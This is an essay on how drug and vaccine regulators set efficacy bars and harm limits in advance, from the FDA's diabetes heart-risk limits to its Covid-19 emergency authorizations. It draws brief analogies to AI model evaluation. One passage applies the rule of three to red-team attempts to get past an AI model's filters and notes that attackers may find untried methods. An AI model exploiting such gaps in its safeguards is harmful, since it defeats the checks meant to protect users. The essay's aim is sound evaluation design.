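CureVac's better argument was that its vaccine had faced a harder test. Only 3% of the sequenced cases came from the original strain, while Pfizer and BioNTech had finished their trial before the new variants were widespread. Almost 80% of the cases were mild, partly because staff asked participants about symptoms twice a week, and vaccines generally do worse against mild disease. The figures of 48% and 95% are therefore not a fair comparison of the two vaccines. That doesn't mean the FDA or the WHO should have relaxed the bar, since people offered the vaccine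 in late 2021 would also have faced the new variants. The low dose may also have contributed to the low result. Each shot contained 12 micrograms of mRNA, against 30 in Pfizer's and 100 in Moderna's, and Kremsner and colleagues could not rule out that this was too little.

No regulator rejected CureVac's vaccine. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) had been reviewing data as they came in since February 2021 and had made no recommendation when CureVac withdrew from the review on 11 October. The EMA's *Questions and answers on end of rolling review for CureVac’s COVID-19 vaccine* (2021) lists two unresolved matters, the vaccine's quality and its "modest" efficacy, but gives no pass mark. CureVac (2021) estimated that approval could come in the second quarter of 2022 at the earliest, by which time it expected to have a second-generation vaccine in trials with the drug company GSK. CureVac withdrew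 its Swiss application a week after leaving the EMA review, according to Swissmedic's *CureVac withdraws authorisation application for COVID-19 vaccine* (2021).

It is hard to say how much the 50% figure contributed to this outcome, because doctors already had several vaccines with much better results. CureVac would probably have struggled to sell a vaccine with 51% efficacy too. It is also unknown whether the EMA would have rejected a vaccine for missing the figure by 1.8 points.

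### Approvals despite a missed endpoint

The FDA's figures lasted a little over three years. In 2020, Pink Sheet's *COVID-19 Vaccine Should Demonstrate At Least 50% Effectiveness, US FDA Says* noted that naming an efficacy rate appeared to set a precedent. But the FDA's *Development and Licensure of Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2023), a revision of the same guidance, drops both figures and asks each company to justify its own estimate and lower bound. Although companies still have to settle these before the trial, outsiders can no longer look up the required figures and check a result against them.

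The FDA sometimes approves ordinary drugs that missed a pass mark the company set in advance. Johnston, Ross and Ramachandran (2023), in *US Food and Drug Administration Approval of Drugs Not Meeting Pivotal Trial Primary End Points*, examined the new drugs that the FDA approved from 2018 to 2021. Of 210 drugs, 21 (10%) had missed a primary endpoint in at least one pivotal trial (a main trial supporting the application).

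A drug could be on the list because one of its trials failed and another succeeded, or because a single trial had two primary endpoints and met only one, so the figure does not mean that one new drug in ten had failed its tests. Such failures are common even for good drugs. Companies often design a trial to have a 90% chance of detecting the effect they expect. If a drug works exactly as expected and the company runs two such trials, the chance that both succeed is 81%, so about one good drug in five will fail at least one trial. A regulator that rejected every drug with a failed trial would reject many useful treatments.

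But the FDA makes every exception after seeing the results, when the company and often the patients are pressing for approval. The law requires "substantial evidence" of effectiveness and lets the agency decide what counts, so reviewers can weigh a narrow miss sensibly or excuse a bad one. Johnston and colleagues' count does not show how many of the 21 decisions were of each kind.

The FDA can approve a drug that missed its target. Setting the target in advance still matters a great deal, because everyone can see that the drug missed it and the FDA has to explain why it approved the drug anyway. An AI developer that released a model above its own threshold could be held to the same standard only if it had published the threshold and the result.

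### One trial or two

The 1962 law called for "adequate and well-controlled investigations", and the FDA long read the plural to mean at least two trials. A second trial reduces the role of luck and guards against faults peculiar to the first, such as an unusual group of patients or a badly run hospital. It is less useful against faults that both trials share, such as a misleading endpoint.

In 1997, Congress loosened the rule by allowing the FDA to accept one trial together with "confirmatory evidence", such as laboratory findings on how the drug works or results from closely related drugs. This evidence differs from the confirmatory trial that a company must run after accelerated approval. The FDA has since approved many drugs on one trial plus confirmatory evidence, especially for cancer and rare diseases. For Covid-19 vaccines, it also asked for at least one well-designed phase 3 trial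 and, for emergency authorization, a minimum follow-up period.

The FDA went further in early 2026, when Marty Makary, the commissioner, and Vinay Prasad, who had taken over Marks's old job, announced in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would be the default. They argued that the agency now has other ways to confirm that a drug works, and that a second trial takes time and money. The two had been stricter about Covid-19 vaccines in May 2025. According to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, they suggested that the FDA's pandemic decisions had not rested on "gold-standard evidence" and called for new placebo-controlled trials.

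A single trial can be enough. The Pfizer-BioNTech trial was better evidence than two small trials that each just passed would have been. Stricter tests are better at ruling out luck. A company could get the same protection from one trial as from two ordinary ones if a useless drug had a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing it, instead of the usual 1 in 40. That trial would need to be larger than either of the two, though generally smaller than both together. If the FDA keeps the 1 in 40 standard and drops the second trial, a useless drug becomes 40 times as likely to get through on trial results alone, and reviewers will have to rely on the confirmatory evidence to catch it.

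## How do regulators set a limit on harm in advance?

The 50% figure for Covid-19 vaccines set a minimum benefit. Regulators also set limits on harm, which resemble AI capability tests more closely than any other part of drug regulation does, because the company has to show that something is absent, or at least rare or small. No trial can prove that a harm never happens, so the regulator has to decide how much harm the trial must rule out. It also has to decide how to recognise a trial that would have missed the harm even if it existed.

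### The rule of three

Suppose a company gives a vaccine to 3,000 people and none of them has a certain severe reaction. The true rate may still be above zero. If the vaccine caused the reaction in one person in 1,000, each participant would have a 99.9% chance of avoiding it, and the chance that all 3,000 avoided it would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%. At any higher rate, that result would be even less likely, so the trial rules out rates above one in 1,000 with 95% confidence.

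If a trial of n people has no events, the highest rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 5% is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A trial of 300 people with no events rules out rates above 1%, and a company needs 30,000 people with no events to rule out rates above one in 10,000.

In its June 2020 guidance on Covid-19 vaccines, the FDA said that companies typically have safety data on at least 3,000 vaccinated people before a vaccine is licensed. It warned that trials might be too small to detect infrequent reactions and told companies to plan for monitoring after launch. A reaction that never appeared among 3,000 people could still affect about 1 in 1,000, or 100,000 people if 100 million were vaccinated.

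The same arithmetic applies to attempts to get past an AI model's filters, though this is an extrapolation from drugs. If testers make 300 independent attempts and all fail, the true success rate could still be 1%, and at that rate someone who tried 1,000 times could expect ten successes. Attackers' success rate may be even higher because they will look for methods the testers didn't try, whereas trial participants are a reasonable guide to later patients.

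### The heart-rhythm test and its positive control

Some drugs for conditions other than heart disease disturb the heart's rhythm. Terfenadine was a popular hay fever pill until doctors found that it could cause fatal rhythm disturbances, mostly in people whose other medicines slowed its breakdown. Its maker withdrew it from the US market in 1998. Deaths like these are too rare for most trials to detect, so regulators check whether a drug lengthens the QT interval, the part of each heartbeat in which the heart's main chambers contract and then recharge. The interval lasts about 400 milliseconds, and drugs that lengthen it can trigger the dangerous rhythm.

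The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree on common standards, adopted a guideline on this called E14, *The Clinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation and Proarrhythmic Potential* (2005). According to *Cardiac Safety Investigations* (2015), the usual study has four arms, in which volunteers take the drug at its normal dose, the drug at a higher dose, a placebo, or moxifloxacin, an antibiotic that slightly lengthens the QT interval. The higher dose matters because some patients will have unusually high levels of the drug in their blood, as terfenadine's victims did.

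The researchers compare the average QT interval on the drug and on placebo at each time point and take the largest difference. Regulators start to worry when that difference reaches about 5 milliseconds. The drug passes if the upper confidence bound on the difference is below 10 milliseconds.

This solves one of the problems with weak tests, because a company gains nothing by recruiting too few volunteers. With too few, the range of plausible effects widens, its upper bound rises above 10, and the drug fails.

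A confidence bound does not, however, protect against a study that cannot detect the effect. Suppose the software that reads the heart traces marks the end of each beat in the wrong place and so misses any lengthening. The study would find a difference close to zero with a narrow range around it, and adding volunteers would only make the wrong answer look more precise. The same could happen if staff took measurements at the wrong hours.

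The study includes moxifloxacin to expose such faults. Moxifloxacin is a positive control, a treatment with a known effect, and if the study fails to detect that effect, its finding about the new drug cannot be trusted. The FDA's *E14 and S7B Clinical and Nonclinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation* (2026) requires that the control lengthen the QT interval by a statistically significant amount and that the study be able to detect an effect of about 5 milliseconds. A control with a very large effect is therefore a poor check, since a study might detect an effect of 30 milliseconds and still miss one of 5 milliseconds. The control's effect should also be close to its usual size and follow its usual time course.

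The FDA now accepts a study without the control if volunteers reached blood levels well above the highest expected in patients, commonly twice as high. If volunteers can't safely reach those levels, laboratory and animal evidence of low risk can be enough instead. Without either kind of support, regulators are reluctant to conclude that the drug has no effect, although an upper bound below 10 milliseconds still makes a true effect of 20 milliseconds unlikely.

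An uplift study could include a similar check, though this too is an extrapolation. One group would use the model, a second would use only a search engine, and a third would get help that is known to work, such as advice from an expert. If the third group did no better than the second, the study could not have been expected to detect uplift from the model either.

Critics of the QT test say it has discouraged useful drugs. A longer QT interval is only a warning sign, and some drugs that act on the heart's electrical channels in a worrying way are fairly safe. Verapamil, a blood pressure medicine, blocks the same channel as many of the dangerous drugs but rarely causes the fatal rhythm, because it also blocks a second channel, which offsets the effect. A company that saw such a signal early might drop the compound rather than pay for more heart monitoring and risk a warning on the label. Companies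 seldom explain why they abandon a compound, so it is hard to know how many good drugs patients lost this way.

A drug that fails the test usually gets closer heart monitoring in later trials, and the FDA may still judge the risk low if the other evidence is good. The guideline does not tell regulators to reject the drug. So if the critics are right, much of the damage came from companies treating a trigger for more testing as a ban.

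### The limits of 1.8 and 1.3 for diabetes drugs

The rule of three doesn't help with heart attacks, because people with diabetes have many of them anyway. A trial has to compare how often they happen with and without the drug, and detecting a modest increase requires many heart attacks.

Before 2008, the FDA approved diabetes drugs because they lowered blood sugar. The trials typically lasted six months and often excluded people with heart disease (Regier, Venkat and Close, 2016, *More Than 7 Years of Hindsight*). In 2007 the cardiologist Steven Nissen and a colleague pooled the trials of rosiglitazone, which had been on sale since 1999, and found 43% more heart attacks among patients taking it (confidence interval 3% to 98%). Congress opened an investigation, and many people accused the FDA of failing to protect the public.

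Rosiglitazone and another diabetes drug, muraglitazar, both raised safety concerns. In muraglitazar's trials, 1.5% of patients taking the drug died or had a heart attack or stroke, versus 0.7% in the comparison groups (FDA, 2018).

The FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008) set two limits on the risk ratio, which is the rate of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths on the drug divided by the rate without it. Before applying for approval, a company had to show that the upper bound of the 95% confidence interval was below 1.8, which ruled out an increase of 80% or more. If the bound was between 1.3 and 1.8, the company could sell the drug but generally had to run a further trial to show that the bound was below 1.3. The limits applied to every new drug for type 2 diabetes, even if early trials had shown no sign of a problem.

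The FDA added that an estimate of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if the upper bound was below 1.8. The lower bound would then be about 1.25, so the trial would have shown that the drug was doing harm even though it met the limit on the upper bound.

Most of the FDA's outside advisers had favoured a single limit between 1.2 and 1.4. The agency probably allowed 1.8 at first because ruling it out takes much less data. If a drug has no effect on the heart, a trial needs about 122 heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths to have a 90% chance of ruling out a ratio of 1.8, and about 611 to rule out 1.3. The looser limit let drugs reach patients years sooner, but in the meantime those patients took a drug that might have raised their risk by well over 30%.

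Earlier trials had recorded far fewer than 611 events. The table shows the FDA's event counts for three drugs and the highest risk ratio consistent with each count if the events had split evenly between two groups of equal size. These ratios are illustrations, not the trials' own results.

| Drug | Events in the original application | Highest ratio left possible | Events in the later heart trial | Highest ratio left possible |
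|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saxagliptin | 40 | 1.86 | 1,222 | 1.12 |
| Liraglutide | 38 | 1.89 | 1,302 | 1.11 |
| Alogliptin | 18 | 2.52 | 621 | 1.17 |

The FDA had expected that many companies could meet the limits by pooling their ordinary trials. But every new type of diabetes drug approved by 2016 had a dedicated heart trial, typically with 5,000 to 15,000 patients, according to Regier and colleagues. The first six of these trials to report results had enrolled almost 50,000 people in total. Companies mostly chose patients at high risk of heart disease, because events accumulate faster among them. This choice also tests the drug on the people it is most likely to hurt, but the results are less informative about everyone else who will take it.

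*Cardiovascular Outcomes Trials in Type 2 Diabetes* (2018) reports that by early 2018, nine trials had results, 13 were under way and companies had stopped four. The trials were meant to rule out harm, and none of the nine showed an unacceptable increase in risk. Four also showed that the drug protected the heart. Empagliflozin cut cardiovascular deaths by 38%, and in December 2016 the FDA approved it for that purpose.

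The trials also revealed harms that the limits didn't cover. Both drugs stayed within the limit for heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths, but more patients on saxagliptin went to hospital with heart failure, and more patients on canagliflozin had amputations. The FDA learned about these harms only because the trials were large and recorded much more than the primary endpoint.

### Why the FDA dropped the limits

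The FDA approved 13 new diabetes drugs other than insulins in the decade after it introduced the limits. Pink Sheet's *Tearing Down The Goalposts (Part 3)* (2018) describes dire warnings at the time that the limits would end diabetes drug development. The limits may still have deterred some companies. Regier and colleagues noted that Bristol-Myers Squibb had left the field and that others had cut their investment because of the costs.

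The ten experts they interviewed disagreed about whether the trials were worth the money. Nissen promised to "fight like a demon" against anyone who tried to abolish the requirement. Robert Ratner of the American Diabetes Association, speaking before several of the favourable results came out, thought the trials had taught doctors very little about heart disease, at enormous cost. Robert Eckel of the University of Colorado argued that serious safety problems would show up in ordinary phase 2 and phase 3 trials anyway. The event counts in the table are evidence against this, because with 18 to 40 events, a 50% increase in risk could easily have gone unnoticed.

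In October 2018 the FDA asked its advisers whether makers of every new diabetes drug should still have to rule out an unacceptable heart risk, even when there was no sign of one. The advisers voted 10 to 9 in favour, according to the FDA's *Summary Minutes of the Endocrinologic and Metabolic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2019). Most wanted to replace the two steps, and many would have accepted a single limit before approval, such as 1.5.

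The agency withdrew the 2008 guidance in March 2020. The FDA's draft replacement, *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), explained that none of the trials had found the kind of increased risk the agency had feared and that some had found a benefit. The draft asks for at least 4,000 patient-years in phase 3, including 1,500 patients treated for a year and 600 with established cardiovascular disease. It sets no limit on the risk ratio. If 1% of patients had an event each year and the comparison group was equally large, there would be about 80 events in a trial programme of this size, enough to rule out a ratio above roughly 1.55. That bound is much tighter than the old applications achieved, but still well above 1.3.

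The scare over rosiglitazone had also faded. The FDA lifted its restrictions on the drug in 2013, after researchers re-examined a large trial. J. Rick Turner (2020), in *FDA's New Guidance for Industry Addressing Evaluation of the Safety*, argued that the 2007 analysis had misrepresented the drug's risk. (He is not the Turner of the antidepressant studies, and he had testified against the analysis at an FDA meeting in 2007.)

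The clean results do not prove that the limits were unnecessary. Even if the nine drugs were a random sample, finding all nine safe would be compatible with as many as 28% of such drugs being harmful, by the exact version of the rule of three. The sample was not random, because several of the drugs worked in the same way, and companies that knew a heart trial was coming had a reason to drop their riskier drugs early. But a regulator cannot demand trials of this size forever because the next drug might be different. The FDA kept its limits for just over 11 years, collected the evidence and then explained in writing why it was dropping them.

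### Margins that drift

The 1.8 and 1.3 limits are non-inferiority margins, the most that a product can be worse than its comparator and still pass. The diabetes trials compared each drug with a placebo, both added to usual care. More often, companies compare a new drug with an effective older one.

Suppose half of patients with an infection would recover untreated, and an existing antibiotic cures 90%. With a margin of ten percentage points, a new antibiotic passes if the trial rules out a cure rate more than ten points below the old one's. The new drug may benefit patients even if it cures slightly fewer of them, because it might have milder side effects or come as a tablet instead of an injection.

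Companies have an interest in a wide margin. *Regulatory Scientific Advice on Non-Inferiority Drug Trials* examined the advice that the European Medicines Agency gave companies in 2008 and 2009. In 40% of its replies about margins, the agency recommended a stricter one.

A careless trial is also easier to pass. If patients forget their tablets, or many of them never had the infection, the cure rates for the two drugs move closer together and an inferior drug looks as good as the old one. In a trial against placebo, the same carelessness would make an effective drug look useless. Without a placebo group, the researchers can't check whether the old drug worked in their trial, so they must rely on its record in earlier ones.

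Even careful trials can lower the standard if each new drug becomes the comparator for the next. Fink's warning about "bio-creep" in vaccines described the worst case, in which every product is as bad as the margin allows. That is unlikely, because a drug exactly at the margin has only a one in forty chance of passing. But if the antibiotic trials are large enough to give an equally good drug a 90% chance of passing, a drug that cures five percentage points fewer patients still has about a 37% chance. Four such drugs in a row would lower the cure rate from 90% to 70% and eliminate half of the original benefit over no treatment.

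Regulators often set the margin so that a new drug must keep at least half of the older drug's proven benefit. This limits the loss at each step, but if each new drug is compared with the one before it, the benefit could fall to a quarter of the original after two steps. An AI developer's standards could slip in the same way if it judges each model against its predecessor, or if its safety framework takes account of what competitors have released, though this is an inference from the drug case. Drug regulators can prevent this by comparing every new drug with the original treatment, or by using a limit that doesn't depend on earlier products. Under E14, each drug's QT effect is measured against placebo, and the 10-millisecond limit stays the same however much the last drug lengthened the interval.

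## What happened to the standards in an emergency?

The FDA collected evidence for 11 years before it dropped its limits for diabetes drugs. In the spring of 2020 it had days or weeks to decide whether to allow unproven products against Covid-19, which was killing thousands of people a day worldwide. It used its power to issue emergency use authorizations. *FDA Emergency Use Authorization* (Food and Drug Law Institute, 2021) begins its history of this power with the attacks of 11 September 2001.

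### The legal test

Under the law, as printed in the U.S. Code (2021), the secretary of homeland security, defense or health must usually first find that an attack, an outbreak or a comparable threat exists or could well arise. The health secretary then declares that the circumstances justify emergency authorizations. Alex Azar, then the health secretary, made these declarations for Covid-19 tests, drugs and vaccines in February and March 2020.

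For each product, the FDA must then conclude that the disease is serious or life-threatening and that it is reasonable to believe the product "may be effective". The known and potential benefits must outweigh the known and potential risks, and there must be no adequate, approved and available alternative. The agency must weigh all the scientific evidence, but this includes well-controlled trials only "if available".

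An emergency authorization comes with conditions. The FDA must make sure doctors and patients are told that it has allowed the product only for emergency use, what is still unknown about the product, and that patients may refuse it. The FDA must also arrange for side effects to be reported, as far as the emergency permits. It may restrict who can give the product and to whom, and require that data be collected on how well it works.

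The permission lasts until the health secretary ends the declaration or the FDA revokes the authorization. The agency may revoke it if the emergency is over, if the product no longer meets the criteria, or if "other circumstances" make revocation appropriate to protect public health. It must publish its reasons. The law leaves all these decisions to the agency's discretion, which gives courts little room to overturn them.

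Full approval requires substantial evidence from well-controlled trials, but in an emergency the FDA could in principle authorise a drug based on laboratory results and data from a few dozen patients. According to *Assessing COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorizations* (Parasidis, Berman and Zettler, 2021), this lower bar lets the FDA respond flexibly but also lets products with weaker safety and effectiveness data reach patients.

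A lower standard can make sense in an emergency. Suppose a disease kills 25% of hospital patients, and a drug has a one in five chance of reducing that to 20% and otherwise does nothing. Giving it to 1,000 patients would save ten lives on average, which might be worth some side effects. But this calculation leaves out how giving the drug to everyone affects the trial that would show whether it works. The legal standard, "may be effective", also has no number attached, so one official could lawfully read it as a 10% chance and another as a 60% chance.

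### Hydroxychloroquine

On 28 March 2020 the FDA authorised hydroxychloroquine, a malaria and lupus drug, and its close relative chloroquine for patients hospitalised with Covid-19. The request came from the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), a federal agency that develops and buys medicines for emergencies. Perrone (2020) reported in *US revokes emergency use of malaria drugs vs. coronavirus* that President Donald Trump had promoted the drugs.

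In a memorandum that June, the FDA (2020) described the evidence it had used. The drugs acted against the virus in laboratory dishes. A brief report on 100 patients in China described improvement compared with an unspecified control group. French researchers had found that the amount of virus fell over six days in 20 patients, compared with a non-randomized control group. The FDA thought it reasonable to assume that less virus would mean healthier patients, so it was relying on a surrogate endpoint as well as very small studies.

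Other small studies had conflicting results. *FDA efficiency for approval process of COVID-19 therapeutics*, a review of the agency's decisions, describes a randomised trial in which 13 of 15 patients on hydroxychloroquine had cleared the virus by day seven, compared with 14 of 15 on usual care. With 30 patients, the trial was too small to settle the question.

The FDA had practical reasons for acting. Doctors were already prescribing the drugs widely, and that demand made it harder to supply patients who took them for approved uses. The side effects were well known. The authorization covered drugs from the national stockpile, and only for patients who could not join a clinical trial.

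The RECOVERY trial, run by Oxford University in British hospitals, supplied much better evidence within about ten weeks. It assigned patients at random to usual care alone or usual care plus one of several treatments, and its primary endpoint was death within 28 days. On 5 June the investigators stopped giving patients hydroxychloroquine because it wasn't helping. The final figures, published in *Effect of hydroxychloroquine in hospitalized patients with Covid-19* (RECOVERY Collaborative Group and Dhasmana, 2020), were 421 deaths among 1,561 patients on the drug (27.0%) and 790 among 3,155 on usual care (25.0%).

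The confidence interval ran from 3% fewer deaths to 23% more. Any benefit was likely very small, at most about one life saved per 130 patients, though the trial did not prove that the drug killed people.

The FDA revoked the authorization on 15 June, 79 days after issuing it and ten days after RECOVERY stopped the treatment. The agency had only preliminary figures from RECOVERY, in which 25.7% of patients given the drug died, compared with 23.5% of those given usual care. It also cited a randomised trial of 150 patients in which the drug did not clear the virus faster.

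Another of its reasons did not depend on new trials. FDA pharmacologists reread the laboratory studies behind the March decision and concluded that those studies had compared the wrong drug concentrations. At the authorised doses, the lungs would probably have contained far too little active drug to stop the virus, and much higher doses would have been toxic. Reviewers might have caught this error in March if they had taken more time.

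The authorization produced almost no useful evidence about whether the drug worked, a question the RECOVERY trial settled with fewer than 5,000 patients. By late May about 2.4 million treatment courses had gone from the stockpile to state and local authorities, though nobody knew how many had reached hospitals. Doctors were supposed to report each patient's outcome, but BARDA had received outcomes for only 1,763 patients. Nearly a third of them had died, and without a comparison group, nobody could tell whether the drug had made any difference.

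Safety reports had the same weakness. By early May the FDA had found 109 cases of serious heart problems in Covid-19 patients taking the drugs, including 80 with a lengthened QT interval, and 25 of the 109 patients had died. Most were also taking another medicine that lengthens the interval. The agency couldn't calculate a rate because it didn't know how many people had taken the drugs.

### Antibody tests

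Antibody tests check blood for signs of a past infection. On 16 March 2020 the FDA let companies sell them without even an emergency authorization. A company had to check its own test, notify the agency, and state on the test report that the test could not diagnose or rule out an infection and that the FDA had not reviewed it. Only certified laboratories were supposed to use the tests.

Shah and Shuren gave the agency's reasons in *Insight into FDA's Revised Policy on Antibody Tests*. Officials needed to learn how many people had caught the virus and whether antibodies protected them, and a wrong antibody result seemed less dangerous than a wrong result from a test for current infection. Shah and Shuren argued that the early tests had produced useful information.

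Within two weeks, 37 manufacturers had told the FDA that they planned to sell tests, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA leaders recount flaws in 2020's open-door policy for COVID-19 antibody tests*. By the end of April there were 164. Some companies falsely claimed that the FDA had approved their tests, or that the tests could diagnose Covid-19. When US government scientists began checking tests themselves, they found a worrying number performed poorly.

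On 4 May the FDA gave manufacturers ten business days to apply for an authorization and submit their data. It also published minimum accuracy figures. A test should detect antibodies in at least 90% of people who had them and give a negative result for at least 95% of people who did not.

When few people have been infected, many of the positive results from a test that just meets these figures are wrong. Suppose 1,000 people are tested, of whom 50 have had the virus. The test finds 45 of them and also gives about 48 false positives, so more than half of the people who test positive have never been infected. If 200 of the 1,000 have had the virus, the same test gives 180 correct positives and 40 false ones. The FDA could set a minimum for the test, but how far a person could trust a positive result also depended on how common infection was where they lived. Shah and Shuren gave the same warning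 and suggested that some people might need two tests.

Jeffrey Shuren, who ran the FDA's device centre, and his colleague Timothy Stenzel later said the March policy had been a mistake. *CDRH officials dissect early-pandemic test guidance missteps* (Oakes, 2021) summarises an article in which they wrote that they would not have allowed the tests on the market without review if they had known what would happen. They also blamed the Trump administration, which had promoted the tests as a way to reopen the economy and required insurers to pay for them. According to Quartz's *The FDA regrets flooding the market with COVID-19 antibody tests*, the agency dropped 225 tests after the May rules took effect, sent warning letters to 15 companies and put 88 foreign firms on a list for import checks.

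Of the four cases, antibody tests are the closest to releasing AI models, though this is an inference and none of these officials made the comparison. The companies evaluated their own products, told the government and started selling. The FDA learned how bad some of the tests were only when somebody else checked them.

### Convalescent plasma

People who recover from an infection have antibodies in their blood plasma, and doctors have given this plasma to sick people for more than a century. In April 2020 the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, began running a national programme that supplied the plasma to Covid-19 patients. By late August more than 70,000 people had received it.

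Everyone in the programme got plasma, so there was no untreated group to compare them with. The researchers did have antibody measurements for the plasma given to about 3,000 patients. Of the patients given plasma rich in antibodies, 8.9% died within seven days, compared with 13.7% of those given plasma with few. The doctors had not known the antibody levels when they treated the patients, which made the comparison more believable than most of its kind. But nobody had assigned the plasma at random, and the comparison could not show whether patients would have done better or worse without plasma.

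Trump announced the authorization at the White House on 23 August, the evening before the Republican convention opened. On 22 August, he had accused a "deep state" at the FDA of delaying vaccines and treatments until after the election. Stephen Hahn, the FDA's commissioner, said at the announcement that plasma would have saved 35 of every 100 people sick with Covid-19.

A fall from 13.7% to 8.9% is a relative reduction of 35% but an absolute reduction of 4.8 percentage points. If antibodies caused the whole difference, plasma rich in antibodies would save about five more people in every 100 than plasma with few. Hahn had overstated the benefit sevenfold. He said the next day that the criticism was entirely justified and that he should have described the figure as a relative reduction.

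The FDA's written decision was more cautious than its commissioner's statements. In it, the FDA said that plasma might be effective but should not become the standard treatment, and that doctors should continue with randomised trials. Plasma probably met the legal standard for authorization, which required only that it "may be effective". But the public heard a claim that, if true, would have made plasma one of the most effective treatments in modern medicine.

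RECOVERY also tested plasma in 11,558 hospital patients, and 24% died within 28 days whether or not they had received it. In February 2021 the FDA limited the authorization to plasma rich in antibodies, mostly for patients early in their illness, and that December it limited the treatment to people with weakened immune systems. By then, roughly half a million Americans had received plasma.

Plasma may help if given early. In a later American trial of 1,181 people who were not in hospital, 2.9% of those who got antibody-rich plasma soon after falling ill needed hospital care, compared with 6.3% of those who got ordinary plasma. The original authorization covered only hospital patients, so for more than a year it allowed plasma mainly for the people the treatment was least likely to help.

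### Vaccines and the two-month rule

A vaccine goes to healthy people, and a bad one could put them off other vaccines too. Marks, the FDA's vaccine chief, said in July 2020 that he was most scared by the third to half of Americans who were hesitant about a Covid-19 vaccine, according to Mezher. He thought the FDA would most likely grant an emergency authorization only after an interim analysis showed that a vaccine worked and was safe. This was much closer to the test for full approval than to the "may be effective" standard.

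The FDA's guidance to companies, published in October, repeated the 50% efficacy bar and asked for a median follow-up of at least two months after the last dose, so half of the participants would have been observed for at least that long. Most serious reactions to earlier vaccines had appeared within about six weeks, and two months would also give some indication of whether protection lasted beyond the body's first response.

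Under the advice, companies also needed safety data on well over 3,000 vaccinated people, covering at least a month after the last dose. They generally needed at least five severe cases of Covid-19 in the placebo group, so that reviewers could check whether the vaccine made the disease worse. They also had to explain how they would continue their trials if volunteers left to get the vaccine elsewhere.

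Pfizer and BioNTech gave the first volunteers their first dose on 27 July and their second three weeks later. Those volunteers could not reach two months after the second dose until mid-October, and half of all volunteers would not reach that point until mid-November. The rule therefore made an authorization before the election on 3 November practically impossible, though Trump had repeatedly suggested that a vaccine might be ready by then.

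The FDA sent the guidance to the White House for clearance in September. Trump said it sounded political and he might not approve it. The *New York Times* reported on 5 October that Mark Meadows, his chief of staff, was among those holding it up. The next day the FDA put the guidance's criteria in an appendix to a briefing paper for its outside advisers, as a summary of advice it had already given to companies. The White House cleared the guidance within hours, and Trump called the rules a "political hit job".

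Trump's complaint had some merit, because the FDA published the rule after the trials had begun and four weeks before an election. But nobody outside the independent monitoring committees had seen how well the vaccines were working, so the FDA could not have chosen a two-month wait to favour or block a particular result. Most of the companies also accepted the delay. In September the chief executives of nine of them had promised to wait for phase 3 results before applying.

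Pfizer and BioNTech announced their efficacy result on 9 November, reached the two-month mark for safety follow-up and applied on 20 November. The FDA's advisers met in public on 10 December and voted 17 to 4 in favour, with one abstention. The agency authorised the vaccine the next day.

The rule could not catch very rare harms. In February 2021 the FDA authorised Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, which about 22,000 people had received in the main trial. It turned out to cause a dangerous kind of blood clot in about three or four people per million, far too few for a trial of that size to measure. The FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention paused the vaccine for ten days in April, after six cases among nearly seven million recipients. In May 2022 the FDA restricted the vaccine to people who could not or would not take another one.

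### Why the vaccines went better

| Product | Bar published before the decision | Who pressed for release | How long correction took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydroxychloroquine | None beyond the legal test | The president; BARDA made the request | Revoked after 79 days |
| Antibody tests | No minimum accuracy | Manufacturers, and an administration eager to reopen the economy | Stricter rules after 49 days |
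| Convalescent plasma | None beyond the legal test | The president | Hahn's claim corrected in a day; use narrowed after about five months |
| Vaccines | 50% efficacy, a 30% lower bound and two months' follow-up | The president; most companies agreed to wait | Johnson & Johnson's vaccine paused after about six weeks and restricted after 14 months |

The vaccines were the only products for which the FDA had published a numerical bar before it decided, and the only ones for which it had large randomised trials. It is hard to tell how much difference the bar made, because the government had paid billions of dollars for vaccine development, the companies expected to need phase 3 trials anyway, and the first results were so good that the vaccines would have cleared almost any reasonable bar. Nobody knows whether the FDA would have rejected a vaccine with 45% efficacy in December 2020, when thousands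 of Americans were dying every day.

The two-month rule is better evidence that a published bar can withstand pressure, because it kept the administration from getting something it wanted. A president who objected to the rule had to attack a specific number that the companies were already following and that outside scientists could defend. There was no such number for hydroxychloroquine or plasma, so an official who opposed them could only argue about whether they "may" work, and it was true that either might.

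How quickly the FDA corrected an authorization depended mostly on whether anyone was collecting good evidence. It revoked the authorization for hydroxychloroquine quickly because RECOVERY, a British trial, happened to be testing the drug. It took longer to restrict plasma, partly because RECOVERY had no results on plasma until January 2021. The government had to set up its own checks of the antibody tests.

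### The cost of waiting and the cost of not knowing

About 40,000 Americans died of Covid-19 in the three weeks between Pfizer's application and the authorization. Britain authorized the same vaccine on 2 December, nine days before the United States did. An earlier US authorization could have prevented only a small share of those deaths, because the first doses were scarce and took about two weeks to give much protection. But those doses went largely to health workers and nursing home residents, and each week of delay probably led to more deaths among the residents.

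The two-month rule accounts for about 11 days of the delay after the efficacy result. Dropping it would have saved some lives but left the FDA with less information about a product it expected hundreds of millions of people to take. If a third of the country was already hesitant, even a small loss of confidence could have caused more deaths than the 11-day delay did, although nobody can measure this.

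A good trial of a treatment could be done quickly. On 16 June 2020, the day after the FDA revoked hydroxychloroquine's emergency authorization, RECOVERY's investigators announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators from about 41% to 29%. The trial had started roughly three months earlier. A health service that gave every patient whichever drug seemed promising in March would have had great difficulty discovering this benefit.

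Many other researchers ran trials, but most were too small. *Mortality outcomes with hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine in COVID-19*, an analysis of the randomised trials, found 63 trials that might qualify for inclusion and obtained results from 28, with about 10,300 patients in total. RECOVERY and a trial run by the World Health Organization supplied nearly two thirds of these patients. The 14 unpublished trials averaged 93 patients each. Many trials of the drugs had trouble recruiting or stopped early.

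Early authorization can make it harder to recruit patients for trials. A patient who can get plasma from any hospital has little reason to join a trial with a 50% chance of getting none. The FDA had warned in its June 2020 vaccine guidance that authorizing a vaccine before the large trials were complete could make it harder to show that the vaccine worked. The FDA also told companies that they should not stop blinded follow-up just because a vaccine was available.

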